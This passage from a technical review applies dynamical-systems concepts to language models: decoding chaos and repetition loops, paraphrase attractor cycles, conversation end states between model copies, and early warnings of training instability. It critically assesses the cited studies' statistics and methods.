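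In about 90 percent of pairs, the two runs produced identical text at first. The perturbation was visible only in the internal vectors, and the distance between the two runs' vectors sometimes shrank, which gives a negative Lyapunov exponent. Then the runs picked different tokens, and the distance jumped and soon levelled off. The remaining pairs followed other patterns.

To estimate an exponent $\lambda$, Jaca and colleagues fitted the curve $d(t) \approx d_0 e^{\lambda t}$ to the distance before it levelled off. This requires a stretch of steady growth, which they did not find. If the distance stays at 0.001 for 200 tokens and then rises to 0.5 within ten, for example, the exponent is zero before the jump, 0.62 over the jump alone and 0.03 over all 210 tokens, so it depends mostly on the interval chosen. Jaca and colleagues conclude that they cannot get a robust global estimate because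 tokens are discrete. Instead, they count the tokens until two runs first differ.

### Chaos or a crossed threshold

Jaca and colleagues interpret the jumps as the form that chaos takes in a system with discrete states. A simpler explanation is that greedy decoding has a threshold. When the two best tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny shift can reverse their order, and the model then continues a different text. A program that prints one story if a number is below 0.5 and another otherwise would show the same jump, without any exponential growth.

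The architecture supports this explanation for the period before the jump. In a recurrent network, a perturbation passes through the same map at every step and can grow each time. In a transformer, information moves from an earlier token to a later one only by going up a layer, so a perturbation in the prompt passes through no more layers than the model has, however many tokens follow. It can feed back into the input only by changing a token, so it cannot grow without limit from token to token while the two texts agree.

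Jaca and colleagues found results consistent with this when they limited each token's attention to the most recent $w$ tokens. The runs diverged almost at once with very small windows and after a delay with large ones. They never diverged with intermediate windows, because the perturbed prompt left the window before any token changed. The remaining text was identical across runs, and the perturbation had not persisted anywhere else.

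The two explanations also predict different waiting times. Suppose one token in 50 has a gap below 0.1 between its two best scores, with gaps spread evenly over that range, and the perturbation shifts the gap by 0.01 in a random direction. One token in 500 is then close enough to flip, and half of those shifts are in the direction that causes a flip, so the wait is about 1,000 tokens. A perturbation ten times smaller would take about 10,000 tokens. If the perturbation instead grew exponentially with an exponent of 0.05 per token, the smaller one would take only $\ln(10)/0.05$, or about 46, more tokens. Measuring the wait for perturbations of very different sizes would help to decide between the two explanations.

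Jaca and colleagues have other evidence for chaos. They plotted which pairs of moments in a run had similar last-layer vectors and found many short diagonal lines, meaning that the run followed a path close to an earlier one for a while and then left it, as chaotic systems do. The vectors also occupied far fewer dimensions than random ones would. But written text returns to its topics anyway, and regular patterns appeared in the plots when the model was writing lists. Feeding human-written text through the model and repeating the analysis would show how much of this structure comes from language itself, since the model would not be generating the words.

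The sensitivity is real under either explanation, and it matters for reproducibility because rounding errors can also flip a token. A monitor could track it more directly through the gap between the two highest token scores, which the model already computes. Farid describes work by Jones that avoids the threshold by feeding back the average embedding of all possible next tokens instead of a single chosen token. This system is continuous and can be chaotic, with positive finite-time exponents, but language models don't normally produce text this way.

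### Repetition loops as wells

Greedy decoding can also lead to repetition, the opposite of chaos. Farid ran GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M on 40 prompts for 320 tokens each. Both models ended in an exact loop on 37 of the prompts, typically repeating a block of 22 or 23 tokens.

Farid compares a loop to a well from which a particle can escape only if random noise carries it over a barrier. The noise is the sampling temperature $T$, and the barrier is the logit gap, the difference in score between the token that continues the loop and a competing token. If $\Delta_y$ is the gap to competitor $y$, the softmax function gives the probability of leaving the loop at one step as

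$$P_{\text{leave}} = \frac{S}{1+S}, \qquad S = \sum_{y} e^{-\Delta_y/T}.$$

When $T$ is small, the competitor with the smallest gap $\Delta$ dominates, and the probability is close to $e^{-\Delta/T}$. Chemists call this exponential dependence on temperature the Arrhenius law. For $\Delta = 2$, the probability is about 0.14 at $T = 1$ and 0.02 at $T = 0.5$.

As long as the model stays in the loop, its context is fully determined, so Farid could compute escape probabilities at every temperature from the scores saved during one greedy run. Random sampling agreed with the calculation to within 0.07. This confirms the calculation but shows little about the models, because the exponential form follows from the softmax function for any model that uses it.

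The barrier's growth is a property of the models. Each repetition adds another copy of the block to the context, which makes a further repetition more likely. The smallest gap was larger in the sixth cycle than in the second for all 36 GPT-2 loops that Farid could compare, and for 35 of 37 in Pythia. For GPT-2, the medians give these odds for the nearest competitor against the loop token at the weakest point of the cycle:

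| Cycle | Smallest gap | Odds at T = 0.5 | Odds at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 2.33 | 0.009 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 3.63 | 0.0007 | 0.03 |

At the lower temperature, eighteen more repetitions make this exit about 700 times less likely relative to continuing.

Whether a model can be trapped forever depends on how the barrier grows. If it rose by a fixed amount per cycle, the chance of never escaping would be positive at every temperature. In most of the loops it levelled off, at a median of about 4.2 in GPT-2, so the model would always escape eventually if it could write for long enough. The temperature at which half of the runs survive $N$ cycles is then roughly

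$$T_{1/2}(N) \approx \frac{\Delta_\infty}{\ln(mN/\ln 2)},$$

where $\Delta_\infty$ is the final height of the barrier and $m$ the number of equally good exits per cycle. For GPT-2 the median fell from 0.67 for one cycle to 0.40 for 1,024 cycles. No single temperature therefore separates looping from free text.

Top-p sampling, a common sampling rule, can make a loop permanent. It keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a total probability of $p$. According to work by Chen and Wang that Farid cites, once the loop token alone reaches probability $p$, the rule excludes every other token and the model cannot leave the loop.

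Larger models had deeper wells, with the median final barrier rising from 3.0 to 4.8 across four Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters. Farid also tested a newer reasoning model, Qwen3-0.6B, on 18 school mathematics problems. It never entered an exact loop, but at a temperature of 0.2 it kept rechecking the same step in slightly different words, and 13 of the 18 attempts ran out of tokens. A monitor that checks only for exact repetition would have missed these failures. The model's accuracy was 28 percent at a temperature of 0.2, 61 percent at 0.6 and 22 percent at 1.0, though with so few problems the difference between 0.2 and 0.6 could be chance.

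### Removing loops without restoring the text

If the theory explains loops, it should help prevent them. Farid compared three controllers on GPT-2 with sampling at a fixed temperature. A text counted as repetitive if it reused more four-token sequences than 95 percent of human texts, and as incoherent if it was less predictable to a second language model than 90 percent of human texts. The rest counted as coherent. With the best fixed temperature, 0.8, 82 percent of the texts were coherent.

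Whenever the first controller detected a loop, it raised the temperature just enough to make escape likely. Starting from a temperature of 0.3, it cut the share of texts with exact loops from 68 percent to 6 percent. But with or without the controller, the texts without exact loops were all repetitive, and no text was coherent.

The second method deleted the loop back to its first token and forbade that token at that position. It removed every exact loop at a temperature of 0.5, but 91 percent of texts were still repetitive. The third method adjusted the temperature continuously according to recent repetition and surprise. Between 21 and 83 percent of its texts were coherent, depending on the starting temperature. Farid had set the strength of the adjustment by hand using three of the prompts. Without those prompts, the best result was 82 percent, the same as with the fixed temperature.

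Farid attributes the failures to acting on the noise when the trap is stored in the context. After the model leaves an exact loop, the repeated text remains in the context and continues to draw the model toward similar text. The theory accurately predicted escape from a particular string of tokens, but that escape was the wrong target for improving the output.

Detecting loops may also not require internal measurements. Farid's detector only checks whether the latest tokens repeat. A dynamical measure would be useful if it gave an earlier warning, and Farid cites work in which signs of a loop appear in the residual stream before they appear in the output.

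### Two-step cycles in repeated paraphrasing

Loops can also span whole texts. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked models to paraphrase a sentence, then to paraphrase the result, for 15 rounds. Each request contained only the latest version, so the state is a single text. The rule is the same in every round, and the system can return exactly to an earlier state, which is impossible when the context keeps growing.

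Successive paraphrases mostly alternated between two versions of the wording, rather than wandering as expected. In one example from GPT-4o-mini, the seventh and ninth paraphrases differed by a single word, while the eighth used different verbs and nouns.

To measure this, Wang and colleagues compared each text with the one two rounds earlier and calculated the edit distance, the share of characters that must change to turn one into the other. They subtracted the average distance from 1 to get a score $\tau$, which equals 1 if the two texts in every pair are identical.

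For English sentences, $\tau$ ranged from 0.60 for Llama3-70B to 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B. $\tau$ alone doesn't prove a cycle, because a text that stopped changing would also score 1. But comparisons between all pairs of rounds showed the alternation directly, with even rounds resembling each other and odd rounds doing the same.

The cycle occurs because the model must change the current text, and the previous version already has the same meaning, different wording and a style the model tends to produce. Wang and colleagues tested this by including the previous version in the request and requiring the new text to differ from both it and the current version. The cycle then lengthened to three steps.

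The cycle persisted at higher temperatures, with random changes of prompt and with switching between four models, so it does not depend on one model's weights. Changing 5 percent of the text after each round had a modest effect, lowering $\tau$ from 0.77 to 0.73 with synonyms and to 0.62 with swapped words. Wang and colleagues probably strengthened the cycle by generating ten paraphrases in each round and keeping the most probable one, since choosing one at random weakened it. They also found two-step cycles in other tasks, including translation back and forth between two languages, although alternation is part of that task.

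Repeated paraphrasing fits the term "attractor" better than the other behaviours in this section. Each step applies the same rule, small changes rarely break the pattern, and intervening on the presumed cause changed the pattern's length as expected.

### A critical temperature

Some physicists compare sampling temperature to the temperature of a magnet, which loses its order abruptly at a critical point. *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages* (2024) finds that correlations within generated text change qualitatively at a temperature of about 1. Texts generated below this temperature contain patterns that repeat at many different intervals. According to Farid's summary, texts become incoherent above it, and their correlations resemble those of natural language near the transition.

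Those correlations follow a power law, so they fade slowly with distance. A correlation that halves every 10 words falls about 500-fold between distances of 10 and 100 words, while one that is inversely proportional to distance falls only tenfold. Physical systems often show power laws at a critical point, which suggests that language models write naturally because they operate near one.

However, a good model should reproduce the statistics of human text at a temperature of 1 whether or not a phase transition exists. Dividing the model's scores by 1 leaves them unchanged, so the model samples from the distribution that training fitted to human text.

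Power laws can also have other causes. *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages* (2026) studies artificial languages with a built-in hierarchy, like that of words within phrases and phrases within sentences. These languages produced power-law correlations without any apparent critical temperature. Power-law correlations are therefore not sufficient evidence of a transition in trained models, though this result doesn't rule one out.

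For practical use, the range of temperatures that produces coherent text matters more than the critical point. In Farid's experiments, GPT-2 wrote coherently most often at a temperature of 0.8, and fewer than a quarter of its texts were coherent at 0.6 or 0.9. The range was wider in larger Pythia models. An operator can find this range by sampling texts at several temperatures, without deciding whether its edges are phase transitions.

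### Conversations that end in the same place

Two copies of a model can also form a loop by answering each other. In May 2025, Anthropic described a "spiritual bliss" state in the Claude 4 system card, its report on tests of the new model. Two copies of Claude Opus 4, left to talk freely, moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to spiritual language, emojis and near silence. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, report that this happened in more than 90 percent of such conversations. Anthropic called it "a remarkably strong and unexpected attractor state" that emerged without intentional training (quoted in Nautilus, *Why Are These AI Chatbots Blissing Out?*).

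One proposed explanation is that each copy replies slightly more enthusiastically than its partner. If each reply were 10 percent more enthusiastic than the last, enthusiasm would grow about 17-fold in 30 replies.

Later measurements suggest that the end state depends on how a model was trained. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* summarizes tests with 200 conversations per model, each 30 turns long. The most common topic was consciousness for Claude Opus 4 (about 35 percent of conversations) and Claude Sonnet 4 (about 72 percent), performativity for Opus 4.6, and the conversation itself for Haiku 4.5. The 35 percent is compatible with the earlier figure of over 90 percent, because it counts conversations whose main topic was consciousness, while the earlier figure counts conversations that reached a particular state.

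Ko and Geiping looked for such end states in models from several companies. Two copies of a model debated 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, and an embedding model turned each reply into a list of 384 numbers. The conversations started in a shared region, then separated by model. Repeated runs ended in similar places, as did runs without assigned sides.

Ko and Geiping's main score for this separation is weaker evidence than it appears. It divides the mean squared distance between one model's final replies and those of its nearest neighbour by the spread of the first model's replies, and they treat values above 1 as a sign of separate regions. But the mean squared distance between two groups equals the spread of the first, plus the spread of the second, plus the squared distance between their centres. The score therefore exceeds 1 whenever the second group has any spread, and two groups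 with the same centre and equal spread would score 2. Four of the eight models scored below 2. The repeated runs are better evidence, although a consistent writing style could also explain them. A stricter test would push a conversation off course and check whether it returned.

When different models debated each other, Claude Haiku moved least toward its partners' usual end regions. Its partners began to comment more on the conversation itself, as Haiku does when talking with copies of itself. Haiku 4.5 did the same in the separate tests, which makes this commentary the best-supported of these end states.

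An unusual end state isn't necessarily dangerous. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) let copies of several models exchange 60 messages and then gave them harmful requests. Models responded safely more often after these dialogues, and most often after dialogues that had reached the bliss state. A vague or mystical reply to a dangerous question also counts as safe, so the models may not have become more careful. Still, a monitor that flagged the bliss state would not be detecting willingness to cause harm.

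### An index borrowed from neuroscience

The studies of paraphrases and conversations analysed text, whereas Ugail and Howard (2026), in *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*, analysed a model's internal activity during generation. They recorded 32 numbers from each of blocks 1, 4, 7 and 10 of GPT-2-medium, which has 24 blocks of layers, while it wrote 256 tokens. They summarised the recordings with measures that neuroscientists use to tell waking from sleep or anaesthesia.

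The first measure describes how long fluctuations persist. For each recorded number, Ugail and Howard formed the running total of its deviations from the mean and cut the result into windows of $s$ tokens. They removed the straight-line trend in each window and measured the remaining fluctuation $F(s)$, which grows roughly as

$$F(s) \propto s^{H}.$$

The exponent $H$ is 0.5 if successive values are unrelated and larger if high values tend to follow high values. The score computed from $H$ peaks at $H = 0.7$, a value typical of the waking brain. Although the measure is meant to capture long-range correlation, the longest window was 32 tokens.

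The second measure, metastability ($M$), captures how much the signals' synchrony varies over time. Ugail and Howard filtered each signal to keep rhythms of about 7 to 20 tokens per cycle, then computed how closely the signals' phases agreed at each token, from 0 to 1. $M$ is the standard deviation of this agreement across tokens. The index $\Psi'$ is the average of the two measures after they are put on a common scale.

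They compared five conditions with 15 texts each. The last column gives the mean and its standard error.

| Condition | What changed | H | M | Index Ψ′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Prompts for proofs, puzzles and plans; temperature 1.0 | 0.721 | 0.041 | 0.411 ± 0.077 |
| Repetition | Prompts to repeat a word or phrase; temperature 0.7 | 0.672 | 0.039 | −0.575 ± 0.098 |
| Noisy sampling | Reasoning prompts; temperature 2.5 | 0.691 | 0.040 | −0.194 ± 0.063 |
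| Pruned heads | Reasoning prompts; 12 of 16 attention heads removed in blocks 20–23 | 0.722 | 0.039 | 0.167 ± 0.088 |
| Weight noise | Reasoning prompts; random noise in the weights of blocks 20–23 | 0.717 | 0.040 | 0.191 ± 0.078 |

Reasoning prompts produced the highest index and repetition the lowest. Ugail and Howard conclude that the index reliably distinguishes different ways of functioning.

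The two damaged models show why the index may be measuring only the text. Information in a transformer moves upward through the blocks, so damage to blocks 20 to 23 cannot affect blocks 1 to 10 while they process a given text. It can affect them only by changing which tokens the model writes, because those tokens become the next input. If the intact and damaged models had written the same text, the recorded numbers, and therefore the index, would have been identical. The differences between these models in the table therefore come from the texts they produced.

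Ugail and Howard acknowledge that the effects are indirect. They report that reasoning in the intact model ranked highest whichever recorded blocks they used. But in blocks 1 and 4 alone, the model with pruned heads scored higher than the intact model (0.444 versus 0.196).

The statistics are also inconsistent. A $t$ value is the difference between two means divided by the standard error of that difference, so it can be recalculated from the table. For reasoning against repetition,

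$$t = \frac{0.411 + 0.575}{\sqrt{0.077^2 + 0.098^2}} \approx 7.9,$$

whereas the text of the paper gives 2.48 and calls the difference non-significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The other values differ as well:

| Reasoning compared with | t from the table | t in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 7.9 | 2.48 |
| Noisy sampling | 6.1 | 4.98 |
| Pruned heads | 2.1 | 1.66 |
| Weight noise | 2.0 | 1.60 |

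The overall test of all five conditions has the same problem: the table gives an $F$ value of about 22.6, but the text reports 3.75. In four of the five conditions, the reported interquartile ranges match the spread implied by the table, which suggests that the mistake is in the test statistics. If so, the conditions differ more clearly than Ugail and Howard state. But a larger $t$ value would not show whether the index reflects reasoning or the kind of text the model wrote.

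The conditions also differed in temperature, vocabulary and repetitiveness. GPT-2-medium was not trained to follow instructions, so a prompt for a proof may not produce any reasoning. Ugail and Howard call for controls that match the outputs.

In such a control for the damaged models, researchers would feed the same saved texts to the intact and damaged versions. The index in blocks 1 to 10 should then be identical, which would check the recording method. A difference in blocks 20 to 23 would reflect the damage itself. For reasoning, the texts can't be identical across conditions, but researchers could match them for temperature, repetition and the model's uncertainty about the next token. Reasoning would still have to score higher, and by a wider margin than when the index is calculated from the word vectors alone or from an untrained copy of the model reading the same texts. To be useful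 as a monitor, the index would also have to predict from the first part of a text whether the rest will go wrong, and do so better than a count of repeated phrases.

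## Predicting unstable training runs

A large training run can fail after weeks of steady progress if the loss jumps and does not come back down. Smaller jumps from which the loss recovers, known as loss spikes, are common. An early warning would let engineers lower the learning rate or change another setting before the loss jumps. Dynamical-systems theory gives an exact condition for instability for simple loss functions, so training is a natural place to test whether it can predict failures in practice.

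### The threshold of 2 divided by the learning rate

Suppose the loss depends on a single weight $\theta$ as $\mathcal{L} = \tfrac12 \lambda \theta^2$, where $\lambda$ is the second derivative, or curvature. The gradient is $\lambda\theta$, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ gives

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\lambda\theta_t = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,\theta_t.$$

If $\eta\lambda$ is below 1, the weight moves steadily toward the minimum at zero. Between 1 and 2, each step overshoots the minimum but lands closer to it on the other side. Above 2, each step overshoots and lands farther away, so the weight swings from side to side with growing amplitude. The threshold is therefore $\lambda = 2/\eta$, which is 20 for a learning rate of 0.1. At that learning rate, a curvature of 19 multiplies the distance from the minimum by 0.9 at each step, while a curvature of 21 multiplies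 it by 1.1, which compounds to about 117-fold over 50 steps.

With many weights, the second derivatives form a matrix $H$, the Hessian. On a quadratic loss, each gradient descent step multiplies the displacement along the $i$-th eigenvector of $H$ by $1 - \eta\lambda_i$, where $\lambda_i$ is the corresponding eigenvalue. The largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, determines whether any direction is unstable.

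In 2021, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that neural networks routinely train at this threshold. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the pattern. Under gradient descent, the sharpness first rises until it is close to $2/\eta$, a phase called progressive sharpening. It then hovers there, at the edge of stability, while the loss keeps falling overall but no longer at every step.

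### Why crossing the threshold does not mean divergence

On a quadratic loss, a run above the threshold would diverge. In a neural network, the curvature changes as the weights move, and the oscillation itself can reduce it. Farid describes a two-variable model of this feedback by Alex Damian and colleagues. Let $q_t$ be the displacement along the sharpest direction and $\lambda_t$ the sharpness. As on a quadratic loss, each step multiplies the displacement by $1-\eta\lambda_t$, but it now also changes the sharpness by

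$$\Delta\lambda_t = \eta\,(\alpha - c\,q_t^2).$$

The constant $\alpha$ is the rate of progressive sharpening, and $c$ measures how strongly oscillation lowers the sharpness. Once $\lambda_t$ exceeds $2/\eta$, the oscillation grows until $c\,q_t^2$ is larger than $\alpha$. The sharpness then falls back below the threshold, the oscillation dies down, and the sharpness starts to rise again.

A model with two weights shows how a crossing can produce a spike and a recovery. The model is trained to make the product $w_1 w_2$ equal to 1, with loss $(w_1w_2 - 1)^2/2$. The solutions form a curved valley, and the curvature across it is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$. In Farid's example, the learning rate is 0.95, so the threshold is 2.11, and the weights start near $(1.6, 0.4)$, where the curvature is 2.74. The loss rises from 0.064 to 0.66 in two steps as the weights bounce across the valley. The bouncing also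 moves them toward a flatter part of the valley, where they settle at a curvature of 2.01, below the threshold.

Farid also measured the sharpness in a single-block transformer trained by gradient descent on the full data set, using 56 learning rates $\eta$ between 0.02 and 4 and three random seeds. In the 144 runs that trained successfully, the final sharpness was between 0 and 21 percent above $2/\eta$, with a median of 7 percent. An alarm set at $2/\eta$ would therefore have gone off in almost every successful run. Whether training failed also depended irregularly on the learning rate. With one seed, training diverged at a learning rate of 1.68 but succeeded at 2.47.

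The sharpness is a poor alarm partly because it measures the steepest curvature in any direction, and the weights may be moving in a different one. For a small step of gradient descent with gradient $g$, the change in the loss is approximately

$$\Delta\mathcal{L} \approx -\eta\,\lVert g\rVert^2 + \tfrac12\,\eta^2\, g^\top H g.$$

This is positive only if the curvature along the gradient exceeds the threshold:

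$$\lambda_{\text{grad}} = \frac{g^\top H g}{\lVert g \rVert^2} > \frac{2}{\eta}.$$

The left side is an average of the eigenvalues, weighted by the share of the gradient's squared length along each eigenvector, so it can never exceed the sharpness. For example, a quadratic loss with curvature 30 in one direction and 1 in the other has a sharpness of 30. At a learning rate of 0.1, this is well above the threshold of 20, but the loss rises only when at least about two thirds of the squared gradient lies in the sharp direction. If that share starts at 1 percent, it passes two thirds after four steps, because each step doubles the size of the gradient in the sharp direction and shrinks it by a tenth in the other.

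In 26 of the trained transformers, Farid found that two to six eigenvalues exceeded the threshold of $2/\eta$ at every step examined. But the curvature along the step, averaged over time, equalled $2/\eta$ to within 0.2 percent.

The curvature along the gradient matches spikes better, but it comes almost directly from the formula for the next change in the loss. A value above the threshold means the loss is about to rise, perhaps on the next step. It doesn't help much in predicting whether the rise will be a brief fluctuation or a spike, which depends on how long the value stays high.

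### How Adam causes its own spikes

Most large models are trained with Adam or a close variant, which gives each weight its own step size. Adam keeps a running average $m_t$ of the gradient $g_t$ and another, $v_t$, of its square:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2.$$

It then moves each weight by $\eta\, m_t/(\sqrt{v_t} + \varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by $\sqrt{v_t}$ makes steps larger for weights with small recent gradients. The relevant curvature is therefore that of a rescaled Hessian. Leaving out corrections that matter only early in training, it is

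$$\hat H_t = \frac{1-\beta_1}{1+\beta_1}\;\mathrm{diag}\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{v_t}+\varepsilon}\right) H_t,$$

and the threshold for its largest eigenvalue is again $2/\eta$. The rescaled curvature can grow even if the loss surface keeps the same shape, because $v_t$ shrinks when gradients become small.

Bai and colleagues show that loss spikes can occur even when the loss surface has constant curvature. They ran Adam on $\tfrac12\theta^2$, whose curvature is 1 everywhere, and the loss fell steadily and then spiked, even with learning rates far below 2, where plain gradient descent converges. An earlier explanation, that spikes occur because regions of lower loss tend to be sharper, therefore cannot fully account for them. With the usual $\beta_1 = 0.9$, the formula predicts instability once $\eta/\sqrt{v_t}$ passes $2 \times 1.9/0.1 = 38$, and the spikes began at almost exactly that value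 for every learning rate tested.

The instability turns into a large spike because $v_t$ reacts late. Since $v_t$ is a running average of squared gradients, it rises only when the latest squared gradient is larger than $v_t$ itself. If the gradient has fallen to a hundredth of $\sqrt{v_t}$, it can grow almost a hundredfold while $v_t$ keeps falling and the effective step size keeps increasing. In one run with $\beta_2 = 0.99$, the rescaled curvature crossed the threshold at step 782, but $v_t$ did not start to rise until step 845. In those 63 steps, the curvature grew by about 37 percent. With $\beta_1 = 0.6$ and $\beta_2 = 0.5$, $v_t$ followed the gradient closely and the loss only oscillated slightly.

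The same sequence appeared in small networks. In a two-layer network, the ordinary Hessian's sharpness settled early, while the rescaled Hessian's kept rising as $v_t$ fell. The rescaled sharpness crossed the threshold at step 179, and the spike began at step 184, when the curvature along the gradient also crossed it. Raising $\varepsilon$ to 0.1 at that moment, which limits the effective step size, prevented the spike. In another network, the rescaled sharpness crossed the threshold ten times but only seven spikes followed, each when the curvature along the gradient was also above $2/\eta$.

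The test closest to a language model used an eight-layer transformer with about 10 million parameters, trained on a synthetic reasoning task. Its loss spiked seven times. Random batches made the measured curvature noisy, so Bai and colleagues took the smallest of three successive values, at steps $t-1$, $t$ and $t+1$. This smoothed measure exceeded the threshold at all seven spikes and nowhere else. But the value at $t+1$ is not available at step $t$, so the match is an explanation of past spikes, not a forecast. They also trained a model with 187 million parameters on 100 billion tokens of ordinary text and examined one of its spikes in detail, with the same result.

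Experiments that change the presumed cause provide stronger evidence. Lowering $\beta_2$ to 0.9 reduced the spikes in the small transformer, and lower values also made spikes rarer in the larger model. Lowering $\beta_2$ shortens the averaging time. Without new gradients, $v_t$ takes about 690 steps to halve at $\beta_2 = 0.999$ and about 14 at 0.95. Bai and colleagues note that many recent language models already use 0.95 or lower. Their theory has therefore been more useful for choosing $\beta_2$ than for monitoring a run. Measuring the curvature requires extra passes through the network, which they describe as computationally demanding for models much larger than 200 million parameters.

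### Spectral Alignment

Curvature is expensive to monitor and gives little notice, so other researchers have looked for signs that appear earlier. Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Alignment as Predictor of Loss Explosion in Neural Network Training*, compare the inputs of a layer with the direction that its weight matrix stretches most. If $u_1$ is that direction and $h^{(i)}$ the layer's input for example $i$, the spectral alignment is the cosine of the angle between them:

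$$\mathrm{SA}^{(i)} = \frac{\langle h^{(i)}, u_1\rangle}{\lVert h^{(i)}\rVert\,\lVert u_1\rVert}.$$

Qiu and colleagues expect a healthy layer to have positive values for some inputs and negative values for others, because it responds differently to different inputs. If nearly all values have the same sign, the layer pushes every input in the same direction. Their calculation for a simple ReLU network suggests that gradient descent then increases the largest singular value of the weight matrix, which enlarges activations and gradients. A few rounds of power iteration can find $u_1$, so the measure adds little computation.

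They tested it on two failures that they had deliberately reproduced, comparing each with one stable run:

| | GPT-2, 12 layers | Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the failure | Attention computed in low precision | Learning rate five times that of the stable run |
| Mean alignment at about −0.2 | By step 6,671 | By step 76 |
| Loss explosion | About step 11,000 | About step 647 |
| Lead time | About 4,300 steps | About 570 steps |

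In the stable runs, the mean stayed close to zero. A mean of −0.2 is a large shift for GPT-2, since the cosine between two random directions in its 768 dimensions typically has a magnitude of about 0.04. The largest singular value of the same weights looked normal until around step 8,000, more than a thousand steps later. The GPT-2 run failed in this way even though it used two common precautions, $\beta_2 = 0.95$ and a limit on the size of its gradients.

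The lead times are impressive, but two failed runs and two stable ones are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. Qiu and colleagues also chose which layer to examine after an analysis of singular values had located the instability. Someone monitoring a new run would have to watch many layers, and the more they watch, the more likely it is that at least one looks abnormal. In the Qwen experiment, the signal appeared so early that it may reflect the high learning rate, which the engineer already knows. Comparing several runs at that learning rate, some that fail and some that survive, would show whether the signal predicts failure or only reflects the learning rate.

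The comparison with simpler measures is also incomplete. Qiu and colleagues reject weight size as a predictor because a largest singular value of 7.5 was harmless in GPT-2, while one of about 2.5 preceded failure in Qwen. That rules out a single threshold for all models, but not an alarm that compares each layer with its own recent values. In GPT-2, the largest activation also separated the failing run from the stable one early. A fair test would allow the same per-model adjustments for every measure.

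### A forecast before the first step

A forecast made before training would save even more computation. Kim, Taniguchi and colleagues attempt one using Koopman analysis in *Residual Koopman Spectral Profiling for Predicting and Preventing Transformer Training Instability* (2026). They run typical inputs once through an untrained transformer and record about 2,000 vectors from the residual stream before and after each layer. They centre these vectors and rescale them so the layer's inputs vary equally in every direction. They then fit a linear map to each layer and compute its eigenvalues. Their risk score is the share of eigenvalues with an absolute value between 0.90 and 1.05, which they call the near-unit mass.

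Kim and colleagues argue that eigenvalues near 1 preserve disturbances from layer to layer, so at high learning rates, noise from training can build up instead of fading. The theory of critical initialization favours networks that preserve signals, but it addresses the risk of losing the signal, not the risk of failing to damp noise. Kim and colleagues acknowledge an exception for networks whose layers initially pass their inputs through unchanged, as in the ReZero method. These networks have a near-unit mass close to 1, yet they usually train stably.

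In the main experiment, a run counted as diverged if its loss exceeded 50 or the length of its gradient exceeded 500. The near-unit mass predicted divergence with an AUROC of 0.995, while the best gradient-based alternative, the number of loss spikes in the first 500 steps, reached 0.758. The results by type of normalization cast doubt on what the score had detected:

| Normalization | Runs | Diverged | Near-unit mass |
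|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | 25 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Post-norm | 69 | 0 | 0.66 |
| RMSNorm | 12 | 0 | 0.16 |
| DeepNorm | 12 | 0 | 0.00 |
| SubLN | 12 | 0 | 0.13 |
| None | 84 | 81 | 0.80 |

Every run that diverged lacked normalization, and only three runs without it survived. Consider a rule that looks at nothing except whether the network has normalization layers. It ranks each diverged run above the 130 normalized runs and ties it with the three surviving runs that have no normalization. Since a tie counts as half, its AUROC is

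$$\frac{130 + 0.5 \times 3}{133} \approx 0.989.$$

This is inside the near-unit mass's 95 percent confidence interval of 0.986 to 1. Applying the rule requires only the network's design and no computation. If the near-unit mass perfectly separated networks with and without normalization, its advantage over the rule would depend entirely on how it ranked three surviving runs against 81 failures. An AUROC of about 0.78 within that group would be enough to produce the overall 0.995.

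The other rows provide little support for the score. Post-norm networks had four times the near-unit mass of pre-norm networks, and neither type diverged. Every eigenvalue in the DeepNorm networks was above the near-unit range, which would normally suggest expansion, but these networks didn't diverge either.

A useful forecast would have to distinguish good runs from bad ones within a single type of normalization, but Kim and colleagues report no AUROC for this. Some of their other experiments come closer. Four versions of a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only some of its feed-forward networks, with near-unit masses of 0.45, 0.58, 0.65 and 0.72, had 1, 2, 4 and 6 failures out of 24, respectively. However, the largest absolute eigenvalue and the error of the linear fit put the four versions in the same order, so the pattern is not specific to near-unit mass. In two versions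 of another architecture, the one with the lower near-unit mass failed more often, with 4 failures at 0.48 and 3 at 0.52, although a difference of one run means little.

Kim and colleagues also present the score as a probability of failure. The predicted probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 28 percentage points, which is too inaccurate for deciding whether to start an expensive run. The score also varied between experiments. A pre-norm transformer had a near-unit mass of 0.16 on one task and 0.42 on another, so a threshold chosen on the first might not work on the second.

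The same study tests Koopman Spectral Shaping, a method for preventing divergence. It adds a penalty to the loss when eigenvalues exceed 1.05 and another when the near-unit mass leaves a target range of 0.3 to 0.5. To limit computation, it does this only every 10 to 20 steps, on half of the layers. In networks without normalization at high learning rates, the method reduced the number of runs that diverged from 16 of 24 to 3, with about 11 percent more computation. Limiting the size of gradients reduced the number only to 12. Other penalties that required the same computation left at least 11 failures, which suggests that the benefit depends on penalizing the eigenvalues specifically.

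Across several treatments of these unnormalized networks, failures did decrease along with the near-unit mass:

| Treatment | Near-unit mass | Diverged, of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 16 |
| Lion optimizer | 0.78 | 11 |
| LAMB optimizer with gradual warmup | 0.68 | 9 |
| Spectral shaping | 0.58 | 3 |

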